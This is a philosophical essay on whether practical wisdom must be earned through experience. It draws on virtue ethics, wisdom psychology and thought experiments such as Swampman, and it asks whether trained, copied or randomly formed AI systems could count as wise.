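Noticing is the easiest to trace to practice. In her first term the teacher gives the detention, because the missing homework is the only fact the rule mentions. The detention makes the boy late to collect his sister from nursery, and the teacher hears about it from the head. The next time a pupil comes without homework, she asks what he does after school. Some years later she often doesn't need to ask, and she has also learned that some sleepy boys were just up late playing video games. One case can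 show her that a detail may matter, but she needs a variety of cases to learn when it does. In familiar situations, a wise person's decisions become largely automatic. Kristjánsson and colleagues attribute this both to earlier cases and to anticipating future ones, so even on their account some of the preparation involves cases that haven't happened.

Some of the details that matter are about the person who has to act. Mario De Caro, Vaccarezza and Navarini, in *Why Practical Wisdom Cannot be Eliminated* (2024), compare an expert firefighter with an untrained passer-by facing the same fire. An act that would be courageous for the firefighter might be a serious mistake for the passer-by. Someone who knew all about the fire would still need to know what she could do, and people mostly learn that by trying.

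### Virtue as a skill

Repeating something does not always make a person better at it. A man who has driven the same road to work for twenty years may drive it no better than he did after the first. In *Intelligent Virtue* (2011), the philosopher Julia Annas uses this difference between routine and skill to explain how people become virtuous. Like the driver, a good pianist doesn't think about each movement, but she can adapt to a stiff keyboard or a slower singer, and she keeps finding things to improve.

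Annas thinks that whether people learn from experience depends on what they are trying to do. A beginner has to learn from somebody, but she also has to understand what is worth following in that person's example. Suppose a new teacher admires an older colleague who excuses pupils from their homework. She could copy him by excusing everybody, but she has learned from him only when she can tell which pupils he would not excuse, and why. She must also want to work things out for herself and improve, or she will teach the same way for the rest of her career. Annas adds that someone with a practical skill of this kind can explain why she did one thing and not another, which allows her to teach the skill and correct it.

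On this account, moral wisdom requires experience in the form of practice, but practice without an effort to understand and improve produces only routine. That would explain why some people are no wiser at sixty than they were at thirty.

Vaccarezza and colleagues collect three reasons philosophers have given for doubting that wisdom is much like a skill. First, skills belong to particular domains, so a chess master may be hopeless at bridge, but practical wisdom is supposed to cover the whole of life. Second, a surgeon who is too lazy to operate is still a skilled surgeon, but someone who sees that a friend needs help and is too lazy to give it is not wise. Third, wisdom includes a view about which goals are worth having, and a skill does not. Annas accepts part of this, since she holds that virtue, unlike other skills, involves a commitment to what is good. If she is right, practice can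 explain how people get better at pursuing good ends, but something else may have to explain why they care about them.

Vaccarezza and Croce go further than Annas and identify practical wisdom with ethical expertise. They think honesty, courage and the other virtues are just the forms this expertise takes in different areas of life. Kristjánsson keeps the virtues separate. He thinks children acquire them first, by habituation, and later develop the wisdom to settle conflicts between them. So he would begin by getting a child used to telling the truth, while Vaccarezza and Croce would begin by training her perception, deliberation and feeling together. Neither side claims to have worked out a programme of moral education in detail.

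### From rules to intuition

In the 1980s the brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, a philosopher and an engineer, described how adults move from following rules to acting well without them. They drew on pilots, chess players and drivers, and later applied the scheme to ethics. It has five stages, which the teacher might go through as follows:

1. As a novice, she applies rules to facts that anyone could recognise: no homework, so detention.
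2. As an advanced beginner, she has met enough pupils to use cues that no rule defines, such as the difference between a sullen silence and a frightened one.
3. Once she is competent, she notices more than she can weigh, so she has to decide what to concentrate on, and she feels responsible for the result.
4. When she is proficient, she sees at once what matters but still has to work out what to do.
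5. As an expert, she usually sees what to do as well, without deliberating.

Feeling becomes important at the stage of competence. A novice can blame the rule when a punishment goes badly, but a competent learner has chosen what to concentrate on and so is glad or sorry about how things turn out. The Dreyfus brothers think a learner who stays detached to protect herself will get no further. Their account therefore relies on felt experience as well as practice, although the feeling seems to matter mainly because it improves the learner's later perception.

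The scheme fits chess better than morality. A chess player finds out whether she has lost when the game ends, but a teacher can punish the wrong pupils for thirty years, grow quick and confident at it, and never find out. Her confidence would feel to her just like expertise. The Dreyfus brothers expect experts to have little to say about why they acted as they did. Annas disagrees, and the teacher's case is a good reason to side with her, because colleagues can question a teacher's reasons but can do very little to check an intuition she can't explain.

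### Correction by other people

The boy knows something about his detention that the teacher doesn't, and she will learn it only if he or somebody else tells her. Shaun Gallagher, a philosopher of mind, argues that people need interaction with others, as well as habituation, to acquire either practical wisdom or ethical expertise, which he treats as distinct.

Other people help someone learn from experience in at least two ways that solitary practice cannot. They report results that she would otherwise miss or would prefer not to see. They also teach her what counts as a mistake. For example, a teacher may think a quiet classroom is a success if she has never heard a pupil describe being afraid of her. But colleagues can also teach her badly. If everyone in a staffroom thinks poor pupils are lazy, a new teacher will be corrected often and end up with worse judgement than she had when she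 arrived.

Some interview research fits this picture. Heidi Igarashi of Oregon State University reviewed interviews with 50 adults aged 56 to 91 (Medical Xpress, 2018). All had been through at least one serious difficulty, such as a death, a divorce or the loss of a job, and were asked how they had coped and whether it had changed their outlook. According to Medical News Today, it mattered whether the people around them expected them to get back to normal quickly or encouraged them to change. The participants were recalling events that were sometimes long past, and someone who has grown wiser may well remember her friends as more helpful than they were. The interviews illustrate Gallagher's claim but don't test whether the word "only" in it is justified.

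### Wisdom and age

Psychologists often study wisdom by giving people a conflict to think about and scoring their responses. *Reasoning about social conflicts improves into old age* (2010), by Igor Grossmann and his collaborators, reports two studies in which people from a representative community sample read stories about conflicts and predicted what would happen next. The studies found that older people more often considered several points of view, allowed for compromise and recognised the limits of what they knew, even though fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems quickly, declines with age.

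*Aging and Wisdom* (Grossmann, Karasawa and Izumi, 2012) then compared 225 people from Michigan with 186 from the Tokyo area, aged 25 to 75. The participants read newspaper articles about conflicts between groups, such as one over whether a poor Pacific island should let in foreign oil companies. In a second session they read letters to an advice columnist about quarrels between siblings, friends and spouses. Coders who did not know anyone's age scored the participants' answers on six aspects of wise reasoning.

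| | Correlation with age, conflicts between groups | Correlation with age, conflicts between individuals |
|---|---|---|
| United States | .53 | .24 |
| Japan | −.01 | −.06 |

A correlation of .53 means that age accounts for about 28 per cent of the variation in the American scores (the square of .53), and a correlation of .24 means it accounts for about 6 per cent. In Japan, age accounted for almost none of the variation. Younger Japanese adults reasoned more wisely than Americans of the same age about conflicts between groups and between individuals. Older Americans reasoned more wisely than older Japanese adults about conflicts between groups, but not about those between individuals.

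Grossmann and colleagues suggest that Japanese children learn early to head off conflicts, while Americans have more conflicts and keep learning from them for decades. The study did not test this explanation. If it is right, a good upbringing can teach people by thirty much of what others learn from years of quarrels. Like most research on age, the study also cannot separate the effects of living longer from those of being born earlier, because it interviewed everyone in the same period. People of seventy have lived longer than people of thirty, but they were also born forty years earlier and went to different schools.

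Later results are mixed. A review of decision-making in later life, also called *Aging and wisdom*, describes a study by Grossmann and Ethan Kross in which older Americans reasoned no more wisely than younger ones about personal conflicts. According to Rakoczy (2017), the ability to take another person's perspective stays about the same through most of adulthood when the task does not favour any age group. PsyPost's *New review suggests that with age wisdom does not always come* (2024) explains that how wisdom changes with age also depends on the test. On the Berlin Wisdom Paradigm, in which people talk through a life problem, scores rise in young adulthood and then level off or fall. Scores on some other measures rise steadily, while older people often do worse on the Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale, a questionnaire.

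The kind of experience people have may matter more than how long they have lived. In *Social class and wise reasoning about interpersonal conflicts*, Brienza and Grossmann (2017) surveyed 2,145 people online and tested another 299 in person. They found that people of higher social class reasoned less wisely about conflicts with others, even after controlling for cognitive ability. One possible reason is that people with less money depend more on their neighbours and relatives and so need to get on with them, though a correlation cannot establish this.

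Studies that follow the same people over time are better evidence of growth. In *Longitudinal Association Between Mindfulness and Wisdom*, Wang and Cheng (2025) surveyed 719 first-year students in China three times and found that their wisdom scores rose steadily. But the students were all growing up, settling into university and getting used to the questionnaires, so nobody can tell which of these raised the scores.

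All of these tests measure less than phronesis. Kristjánsson and colleagues criticise the leading psychological model of wisdom for neglecting emotion and for being vague about its moral component. A dishonest negotiator could score well by seeing every side of a dispute and predicting a compromise, while planning to cheat both parties. Grossmann and his co-authors cite studies in which wise reasoning was associated with more helpful behaviour, so the scores probably have some bearing on how people act. Still, when earlier psychologists measured people's stage of moral reasoning, they found it was only weakly related to what those people did.

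### Hardship

Many people believe that suffering, more than the passing of time, makes a person wise. Anna Dorfman, a psychologist who studied the question, told PsyPost that the idea had sounded to her and her colleagues "a bit like wishful thinking" (*Longitudinal study examines the effects of adversity on wise reasoning*, 2022). Much of the support for it comes from asking people once, after a bad event, whether they have grown. A widower may sincerely report that he is wiser now, but he is relying on his memory of what he was like before.

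When researchers measure people repeatedly, growth is harder to find. According to *Do stressful life events impact long-term well-being?*, such studies more often show stability or decline after adversity, on outcomes such as empathy and life satisfaction, though most lack a matched comparison group of people who had not faced the adversity. In *Growth following adversity is rare*, Bonner, Hankin and colleagues (2025) followed 682 children and adolescents. Those who had faced more adversity at the start did not develop more self-control or emotional stability than others, and those whose troubles increased tended to develop less. A small group did grow despite adversity, and Bonner and colleagues suspect that people believe in the benefits of suffering because they remember this minority. It would be odd if hardship reliably made people wiser without also improving their self-control and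 emotional stability, though these traits are not the same as moral wisdom.

In *None the wiser*, Dorfman, Moscovitch and colleagues (2021) measured wisdom four times over a year in 499 people who had experienced different kinds of adversity. PsyPost reports that looking back on the event from an observer's perspective could help people sustain their wisdom. A year is a short time in which to look for growth in wisdom, and the researchers had no record of how wise anyone was before the study began.

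So neither years nor troubles are enough to make someone wise. Carolyn Aldwin, who worked with Igarashi on the interviews, says in Oregon State University's *How people cope with difficult life events fuels development of wisdom* that those who found new meaning were generally "the people who had to work to sort things out". Annas says something similar about skills such as playing the piano.

### How people look back

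Glück and colleagues tried to identify which ways of working through an experience go with wisdom. Few people in a random sample are very wise, so they used newspapers and radio to invite the public to nominate wise acquaintances. Forty-seven nominees took part, along with 123 other people from the same region. The nominees and 47 matched participants described the most difficult conflict they had been in, and raters judged how far each account showed a realistic sense of control, openness, reflectivity, regulation of emotion, and empathy. The same people also took the Berlin test, in which they discussed what someone might do when he realises that he has not achieved what he once wanted. Those whose accounts scored one standard deviation higher tended to score .45 of a standard deviation higher on the test. But the accounts and the test were collected at roughly the same time, so it is unclear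 whether these qualities produce wisdom or result from it.

Interviewees also dealt with painful memories in two ways. One parent, whose son was born with severe mental disabilities, called him "my greatest teacher" and described an ongoing process of learning. A cancer survivor was grateful, regarded the matter as closed and no longer thought about the illness. Glück and colleagues call the first approach exploratory and the second redemptive. Exploratory accounts were associated with wisdom, and redemptive accounts with well-being. *Wisdom and Meaning in Emerging Adulthood* (Webster, Weststrate and colleagues, 2017) found a similar pattern in young adults, whose wisdom was related to drawing lessons from stressful memories but not to turning them into something positive.

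Even this kind of reflection does not seem to make people wise about everything in their lives. When Glück and colleagues had raters judge each person's accounts of a conflict and of another difficult event, the wisdom scores for the two accounts correlated at only .31 on average. A woman may have thought hard about a quarrel with her father but very little about her illness.

To find out whether reflection *causes* wiser reasoning, researchers have to change how people reflect. *Training for Wisdom* (Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues, 2021) reports two diary experiments that did this. In one, 149 people in Canada kept a diary for four weeks. On days when something had happened between them and other people, half wrote about it in the usual first person and half in the third person, using their own names ("Chris feels" instead of "I feel"). Before and after the four weeks, everyone wrote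 about a recent conflict. Raters who did not know which group each person was in scored these accounts for intellectual humility, attention to other viewpoints and three other themes.

The third-person writers improved a little (r = .117), while the other group's scores did not change. But after the training, the two groups' scores did not differ significantly. The second experiment, with 406 people online, lasted a week and included a third group with no instructions about pronouns. All three groups improved, the third-person writers most (r = .186, against .102 and .089), and their final scores were significantly higher than those of the others. That final difference was small (r = .08), corresponding to less than one per cent of the variation in scores.

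Because participants were randomly assigned to a way of writing, these experiments are the best evidence here that the manner of reflection makes a difference, at least to how people write about their quarrels a few days later. They do not show that reflection matters more than the amount of experience. For quarrels between individuals, the American correlation between age and wise reasoning (.24) was somewhat larger than the third-person writers' overall improvement in either experiment, though the correlation reflects age differences of decades, while the diaries took weeks at most. The research does support the view that experience alone does not reliably make people wiser, and that people who examine their experience with some distance and curiosity tend to learn more from it.

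### Is any of it necessary?

To show that experience is necessary for wisdom, researchers would need to study people without any experience and see whether they failed to become wise, but no such people exist. Even the youngest participant in the Canadian experiment, who was 17, had years of practice, feeling and family life to draw on. Glück and colleagues propose in their model that wisdom cannot keep developing without experiences that challenge a person's view of the world. They did not test this in their study, since they asked every participant about a difficult conflict and had no comparison group.

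Some of their interviews suggest that the challenge need not be a dramatic event. Participants could not always say what had changed them. They had struggled with a problem for a long time until a conversation or a book gave them a new way of looking at it. A reader who gets an insight from a book is using someone else's experience, but the interviews cannot show whether she could have understood it without the years of struggle.

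Personal involvement can make people judge less wisely. Grossmann and Kross found that younger and older adults both reasoned more wisely about other people's problems than about their own, and the third-person diary was an attempt to give people some of that outside view of themselves. This finding weakens the claim that a person must be living through a situation to judge it well. But someone who reasons wisely about a friend's divorce has usually had attachments and disappointments of her own, and she may be drawing on them.

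Neither diary experiment had a group that wrote in the evenings about a stranger's quarrels. On days when participants had no social event of their own to report, the program skipped the exercise. Such a group could have shown whether the events need to be the writer's own, but not what someone with no life history would learn from them.

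## Must wisdom be earned, or is it enough to have it?

In several thought experiments, philosophers imagine someone who receives a complete character all at once, without the practice or life history that normally form one. If such a person could be wise, practice and a life history are at most ways of getting wisdom. If she could not be wise however well she judged and acted, such experience is constitutively necessary for wisdom, as military service is for being a veteran.

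The stories separate how a trait arose from what the trait is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a virtue as a well-entrenched disposition that "goes all the way down". On that definition, virtue depends on how deep the trait goes, not where it came from, so it is more like a pot's hardness than like being a veteran, which requires having served.

### The transformation machine

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) asked readers whether they would spend their lives floating in a tank while electrodes gave them any experience they wanted. He expected them to refuse, partly because people want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has spent years in a tank is neither brave nor kind. So he then imagined a transformation machine, which turns its users into whatever sort of person they would like to be, as long as they remain themselves.

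Suppose the new teacher who gave a sleepy boy a detention uses the machine to get the judgement of a colleague who has taught for thirty years. When she next sees the boy, she asks him what he does after school. She can now spot tired children and be patient with them as her colleague does, but she has not lived through any of his thirty years of teaching.

Nozick assumes that the machine works, so that its user really becomes the new sort of person. He is most disturbed by such machines' "living of our lives for us". Alvarez-Abarejo (2025) reports in *On Virtue Epistemology and Artificial Intelligence in Education* that Nozick also said using the machine can seem like cheating, and wondered whether people who could use it as often as they liked would have anything left to do. These are good reasons for the teacher not to use the machine. But they concern what makes a life worth living, and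 she could miss something valuable by using it and still judge well afterwards.

*The Experience Machine*, a teaching page from the University of Notre Dame's God and the Good Life, presents two ways of curing the common cold for students to compare. One person trains as a doctor and finds the cure through her own work. The other gets the medical talent, the cure and the experience of discovering it from machines. Many students will prefer the first life. But a patient with appendicitis would have no reason to avoid the second doctor, whose talent is as real as the first doctor's.

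### Zagzebski on acquired virtue

Linda Zagzebski distinguishes virtues from skills but thinks both usually take practice. In *Virtues of the Mind* (1996), she defines a virtue as "a deep and enduring acquired excellence of a person", which includes a characteristic motivation and reliable success in achieving its aim. Acquiring one takes time and work on the person's own part. *What a Virtue is* (2006), a set of reading notes on the book, quotes her remark that "Conversion does not produce instant virtue". If a virtue must by definition be acquired this way, the teacher has no new virtues on Monday, whatever she does for the boy.

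Zagzebski includes it because the time and effort of acquiring a virtue partly explain why the virtue is deep and lasting, why it helps define who someone is, and why people hold her responsible for it. To convey this depth, she suggests thinking of the qualities people would mention if asked to describe someone after her death.

But if years of experience matter because they deepen a person's character, a machine that deepened its user's character as much would serve the same purpose. Alvarez-Abarejo accepts that a machine might one day do this, and relies instead on the objection that its user could never take full credit for the improvement.

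She also reports Zagzebski's doubt that the machine would supply virtue. A dose of motivational power might enable a weak-willed person to resist temptation, but that is continence and not yet virtue. The teacher might leave the machine able to suppress her irritation with the boy, while her colleague feels none. This is a fair objection to a machine that only strengthens the will, but not to Nozick's, which could just as well make the teacher someone who isn't irritated.

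Annas emphasizes activity in a passage quoted by MacIver (2021), writing that a virtue is not the passive product of a string of outside impacts. She mentions Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, who may have converted to kindness in one night but went on becoming a compassionate person afterwards. On Christmas morning he had seen that compassion was worth having but did not yet have the habits that go with it. If the ghosts had given him those habits too, it is hard to say what the following years would have added to his character. His case supports the causal claim that a change of heart is not enough, but gives less support to the claim that nobody could receive the habits that same night.

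Zagzebski allows for exceptions. She says that nobody fully controls how they acquire a virtue, and that the virtues of creativity may not come from habituation. Her definition, she says, might also not apply to higher-order virtues, and practical wisdom is one of her two examples. So although she defines virtue as something a person must have acquired over time, she does not claim to have shown that this is true of wisdom.

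### Credit for one's character

Credit for becoming good is different from credit for being good, and the teacher seems to lack only credit for becoming good. A man who has fought his way out of alcoholism deserves admiration that his brother, who never cared for drink, does not. But if both are now content to refuse a third glass, it would be odd to call only the first man temperate. And nobody calls a woman's patience fake because she learned it from a patient mother.

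A defender of the historical view can reply that the history of the teacher's values matters for reasons besides effort. If someone else installed those values, they may not really be hers, and what she does for the boy may be the machine's achievement. Philosophers have discussed this worry at length in the debate about moral responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism*, many compatibilists, who think people can be responsible even if earlier events determine everything they do, want to show that some histories, such as brainwashing, undermine responsibility while others, such as an ordinary upbringing, do not.

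Harry Frankfurt thought that if a man is wholeheartedly behind the desire he acts on, and the desire fits with the rest of his mind, "it really does not matter how he got that way" when we judge his responsibility. Philosophers call this position internalism, because it makes responsibility depend only on what the person is like inside when he acts. Externalists think two people could be alike inside and do the same thing, yet differ in responsibility because of how they came to be that way.

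Externalists have a powerful example in Mele's *Moral Responsibility* (2025). A woman has worked hard to become exceptionally nice. One night, without her consent, manipulators replace her values with those of a ruthless killer, and the next morning she acts on them. Most people feel some inclination to excuse her. But Frankfurt would have to hold her responsible if she was now wholehearted about killing and her new desires fitted together.

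Mele uses cases like this to argue that a person is not responsible for an act if four things are true:

1. for years, his values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing;
2. he was responsible for having those values;
3. recent manipulation, which he neither agreed to nor was responsible for, suddenly made the act attractive to him;
4. as a result, he either cannot bring himself to do otherwise, or could do so only because of other values that came from the manipulation and are radically unlike his old ones.

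This condition does not apply to the teacher, since she agreed to the change and had never been opposed to patience. Mele's condition is negative, because it rules out one kind of past without requiring anyone to have a past. A positive condition would require people to have already acted, or to have a history of a certain kind, before they can be responsible for anything. Only a positive condition would help someone who thinks wisdom must be earned, and the story of the nice woman does not support one. It shows that a person can be robbed of a character she made, which cannot happen to someone who never had an earlier character.

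### People with no past

David Zimmerman coined the term "instant agents" for agents who "spring full-blown into existence". Mele's example is Athena, who appears by magic with a full set of beliefs, desires and values, and can shed any values she dislikes. He thinks that if she keeps a value she could have dropped at once, it seems to be her own from the start. If Athena is possible, she could be responsible for the first thing she does, and no positive condition can be right.

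John Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that to be responsible, people must make the processes that produce their actions their own by taking responsibility for them. To do this, they must see themselves as agents whose choices affect the world, and as fair targets for attitudes such as gratitude and resentment. These beliefs must also be based on evidence in an appropriate way. A child gets such evidence by seeing what happens when she pushes her brother or shares her lunch. If only evidence of that kind is adequate, nobody can be responsible without experience as practice, and Athena is not yet responsible for anything.

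Mele replies with the case of Phil, a generous man who has long believed, for philosophical reasons, that nobody deserves praise or blame. One night, surgeons implant the opposite belief without drawing on his experience. The next morning he helps to build a house for a charity, as he often does on Saturdays, and this time he thinks he deserves some credit. Few readers would deny him credit because of where that belief came from. But Phil's kindness grew out of his past, so his case doesn't fully answer Fischer and Ravizza. It challenges one part of their condition, the requirement that this particular belief have the right origin.

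Children are a harder case for anyone who thinks good character must be earned. Every responsible adult was once responsible for an act for the first time, perhaps helping a playmate find his shoes. That kindness came from a character the child was not yet responsible for. If responsibility for an act always required earlier responsibility for one's character, the first responsible act could never happen, and neither could any later one. A historicist can still say that responsibility comes in degrees. Mele thinks that someone who is not at all responsible for what led to an act may lack full-blown responsibility for the act, and this would apply to instant agents as well as small children.

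He does not say whether instant agents are responsible or claim that Athena is possible. He suspects that the stories are hard to judge because they combine a beginner's first act with a grave adult deed, such as a murder, which is a reason to put little weight on immediate reactions to them. Responsibility also differs from wisdom, since a fool can be fully responsible for a foolish choice. The debate does give reason to question the claim that an agent's reasons cannot be its own unless it has earned them. Nobody has shown this for people, so a critic of machines cannot simply assume it.

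### Swampman and the sister

Another argument for the historical view doesn't depend on credit. The American philosopher Donald Davidson published it in 1987 as a short piece of science fiction. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into his physical replica. The replica, Swampman, leaves the swamp, appears to greet Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy, and nobody can tell the difference.

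Suppose the lightning strikes the sister from the evening of the songs. Her replica listens to her brother play and later asks him about the rent, just as she would have, in the same careful voice. The replica also seems to remember lending him money fifteen years ago. Both sides can agree that this memory is false, because the replica did not exist then.

Davidson goes much further. Ruth Millikan's *On Swampkinds* quotes him as saying that the replica cannot recognise anything, since it never came to know anything in the first place, and that he cannot see how it could have thoughts or mean anything by its sounds. If he is right, the replica has not judged the brother's situation at all, wisely or otherwise. Wisdom would then constitutively require a history of some kind, because it involves thinking about the people and things in a situation.

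A comparison with photographs makes the idea more plausible. A picture of Anna may look just like a picture of her identical twin, but it is a picture of Anna because she stood in front of the camera. Similarly, some philosophers hold that a thought is about rent because of the thinker's past dealings with rent, or with people who taught her the word. Teleosemantics, one such theory, says that mental states get their content from functions that evolution and learning gave them, and Swampman has no history of either.

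Many philosophers find the result incredible. Dan Ryder reports in *Teleosemantics and Swampman* that the Swampman problem was the most important factor keeping colleagues he informally asked from accepting teleosemantics. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* calls people who believe that a chance duplicate would have contentful thoughts "Swampman intuitionists". They can point out that the replica would comfort the brother if he cried and move a cup before he knocked it over, and that this behaviour is hard to explain unless the replica has noticed him and the cup. The historical theorist will answer that whether the replica notices anything is the point in dispute, and that a structure inside a head cannot by itself determine which of two identical brothers a thought is about.

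The two sides may disagree less about the brother than they seem to. By the end of the evening, the replica has watched him play and heard him answer its question. A defender of Davidson could allow that it is starting to have thoughts about him, since it has now had dealings with him. That would take an evening of contact rather than half a lifetime. Contact is less than practice, because it does not involve correcting mistakes, and much less than the life history that Sparrow asks of a moral agent. Ryder notes that the replica might have conscious feelings even on the teleosemantic view, so felt experience is a separate matter.

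The contact may not have to be first-hand. Mele imagines "minutelings", cloned human bodies that technicians keep unconscious for years. The technicians then give each body a copy of a real person's psychology, including apparent memories, and it wakes up and lives for no more than a minute. Mele thinks a minuteling could have beliefs and values even if Davidson is right about Swampman, because its psychology is causally derived from a real person's. A minuteling copied from the sister would be wrong to think it had lent anybody money, but it could still have thoughts that were really about rent.

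### Three machines with the same weights

Computers make it routine to copy what a machine has learned. Suppose engineers train machine A through ten million trials to advise hospital staff on how to break bad news. They then copy its weights onto a second computer, machine B. In a third computer, machine C, a fault fills the memory with random numbers that happen to match those weights. With the same program and inputs, all three give the same advice, apart from any random choices built into the program.

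C is as far-fetched as Swampman. If A has a billion weights of sixteen binary digits each, the chance of random digits matching all of them is one in 2 to the power of 16 billion, a number with about 4.8 billion decimal digits.

To see what history contributes, we can assume that A's dispositions are good enough for wisdom and that its training counts as the right kind of experience. Both assumptions are controversial, but without them no machine in the example would be wise, and there would be nothing to compare.

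| What wisdom requires | A, trained | B, copied | C, formed by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right dispositions now | Wise | Wise | Wise |
| The right dispositions, and no manipulation that replaced an earlier character | Wise | Wise | Wise |
| Thoughts connected to real things by a causal history | Wise | Wise | Not wise at first |
| Having done the work oneself | Wise | Not wise, unless B counts as the same agent as A | Not wise |

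The second row adapts Mele's negative condition from responsibility to wisdom. Training changes A without its consent, but before training A had no settled character to lose. If A had instead spent years developing values for which it was responsible, and engineers reversed them overnight, it would resemble the nice woman who woke up as a killer.

Everything in the last row depends on whether B inherits A's history, and "history" can mean two things. In one sense, B inherits the effects of A's practice, because A's trials helped shape B's weights. If A had met different cases in training, B would give different advice. C inherits nothing from A in this sense, because C would have the same weights if nobody had built A.

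But B did not do what A did. If A once told a nurse to be blunt with a frightened patient and B apologized, B would be apologizing for something another machine did, unless the two are one agent. Mele mentions a similar puzzle about minutelings. He believes that a minuteling and the person whose psychology it received are different persons, but someone could hold that they are the same person in two places at the moment of copying. That view is less strange for software than for people. Users of a chatbot say they are talking to the same model even though thousands of computers may be running it, few of which took part in its training.

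Suppose machine A becomes wise through experience, and its program is then copied to machine B. Anyone who thinks wisdom has to be earned must decide whether the agent is the individual machine or the program. If it is the machine, B has earned nothing, and moving a wise program to a new computer would destroy its wisdom without changing its advice. If it is the program, B has A's past because they are the same agent, and a history can be copied as easily as a file. Neither view is contradictory, but both make it harder to believe that A's history was what made it wise.

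C is also a problem for the view that only present dispositions count. If asked why it recommends a pause after the diagnosis, C may answer that patients in earlier cases needed time to take it in. That answer would be true from A, because it describes A's training, but false from C. A wise adviser should also know how far to trust her own judgement, and C, unlike A, has no record to support its confidence. Defenders of the view can reply that C is wise about patients and mistaken about itself. C could correct the mistake by learning about its own origin, and its advice would stay the same.

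C is lucky to have its abilities, but since its memory filled up, its answers have come from a settled ability, as a born linguist's do. C therefore differs from Aristotle's pupil, who gets a sentence right by chance and will probably get the next one wrong.

### What experience may still be needed for

If C could become wise after a short time in its surroundings, then long practice and a life history are not part of what wisdom is. Experience could still be the only practical way to produce wisdom. C is so unlikely that nobody will ever get a wise machine by luck, and no engineer knows how to set a billion suitable weights by hand. B also depends on experience, since it exists only because A went through its trials.

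B also shows that a wise agent need not have done the practice itself. The requirement that somebody must have learned from experience is much weaker than the requirement that the wise agent itself must have. Because people cannot copy a brain, they have usually had to gain wisdom from their own experience, except where they learned from another person's advice or writing. A machine could meet the weaker requirement on its first day of use.

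The need for evidence changes in a similar way. A patient has little reason to trust a surgeon's identical twin who has never operated, because twins do not share their training. But a hospital that has watched A handle ten thousand difficult conversations well has good reason to expect the same from B or C in similar conversations, once someone has checked that their files match A's. If A had never existed and the hospital had simply found C, the staff would have to test C from the beginning, and until then they would have no more reason to follow its advice than to toss a coin.

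## Does machine learning count as experience?

Nobody will ever switch on a machine like C, whose weights came from a fault. Real learning machines resemble A, which went through millions of trials, so their designers can reject the third premise of the argument from experience outright. They can say that machines do have experience, because engineers make them by having them learn from it. This reply uses "experience" to mean practice, and doesn't show that machines have a life history or feelings.

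### From draughts to virtue

Computer scientists have long used the word "experience" to define machine learning. Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997) defines a program as learning from experience if its performance at some class of tasks, judged by some measure, improves with that experience. For a program that learns draughts, the task is playing the game, the measure is the share of games it wins, and the experience might be games against itself. For a program that learns to steer a car, the experience might be camera images recorded together with a human driver's steering.

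Mitchell therefore uses "experience" to cover more than practice. The draughts program makes moves and loses games because of them, whereas the steering program only studies a recording of a driver's practice. The definition also doesn't require the task to be worth doing, so a program that got better at defrauding pensioners would satisfy it.

Stenseke notes that designers have several times proposed virtue ethics as a recipe for moral machines because it emphasizes character and moral development. In *The Virtuous Machine*, Berberich and Diepold (2018) compare machine learning, which improves a machine's performance through experience, to Aristotle's account of how people improve their virtues. So if one equates the machine's task with acting virtuously, a machine based on virtue ethics "appears possible". They take Aristotle's remark about the young to mean that no machine can be practically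 wise until it has learned from realistic data. They therefore agree with the critics that wisdom comes only through experience, but disagree about whether machines can have experience.

Berberich and Diepold's inference depends heavily on its "if". For Aristotle, a person can do a just act without doing it justly, and a performance measure covers only the act. By that measure, the niece who repeated her mother's words to her uncle would get full marks. Berberich and Diepold set aside whether their machine would have true morality or only simulate it. They use "moral" as AI researchers use "intelligent", for behaviour that people could not distinguish from a human's. If their inference works, it therefore establishes functional morality. A designer who wants more has to show that learning also gives the machine the right kind of internal state.

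### Virtues as learned dispositions

In *Artificial Moral Cognition*, Howard and Muntean propose an account of moral dispositions called moral dispositional functionalism. Functionalists think a state counts as a belief or a fear because of what causes it and what it causes, whatever it is made of, just as a mousetrap can be made of wood or plastic. On this view, honesty would be whatever inner state leads someone to notice chances to deceive people and pass them up, in both familiar and unfamiliar cases. A network with such a state would have the disposition to be honest.

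Muntean and Howard (2016), in *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)*, describe an agent that learns from data on typical human behaviour instead of following a list of rules. It finds moral patterns in these data, which it uses together with a set of dispositional traits to learn to classify actions as right, wrong or neutral. In a new situation, it should predict behaviour consistent with the cases it learned from.

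One of Howard and Muntean's examples is based on Garrett Hardin's lifeboat, in which fifty people sit in a boat with room for ten more while a hundred others swim around it. A network might receive numbers for the free places, the state of the swimmers and what somebody in the boat did, and return a label. It would have to learn from the cases, without being told, that turning away an eleventh swimmer differs from turning away the first.

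They favour neuroevolution for producing such a network. A program creates many networks with different weights, scores each one on the data, discards the worst, makes slightly altered copies of the best and repeats the process. In the simplest version, each network keeps the weights it began with, so the population improves but no single network learns. Aristotle denied that people have virtues by nature, as they have sight, but such a network would have its dispositions by nature. Like machine B's, they would come from trials that others went through. This difficulty disappears if designers also let each network adjust during its own lifetime.

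Typical cases can also be bad examples. What people typically do in a lifeboat may be cowardly, and an agent that stays consistent with such cases will be cowardly too. Functionalism itself does not require typical data, so better people could supply better cases, but somebody would have to decide who those people are.

### Ten trials of sharing

A much simpler agent shows how practice could produce a disposition. It lives in a simulated nursery and has some crayons. When another child asks for one, it shares or refuses. It stores a single number, V, which is its estimate of how good sharing is and starts at 0. Each time it shares, it receives a reward, r, and replaces V with

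V + 0.1(r − V).

The part in brackets is the difference between the reward and what the agent expected. The agent moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward, so it learns quickly when the difference is large and slowly when it is small. If sharing always earns the same reward, V after *n* trials is r × (1 − 0.9ⁿ). The table shows two agents that must share on every occasion because a timetable requires it, so they differ only in their rewards.

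| Acts of sharing | V when r = 1 | V when r = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 0.19 | −0.19 |
| 5 | 0.41 | −0.41 |
| 10 | 0.65 | −0.65 |
| 22 | 0.90 | −0.90 |

Suppose that both agents rate refusing at 0 and that, once the timetable ends, each does whatever it rates higher. The agent in the middle column will share its crayons and the other will keep them, even though the same children asked both agents, took the same crayons and drew the same pictures. The difference comes entirely from r, so the agents learned nothing from the events themselves.

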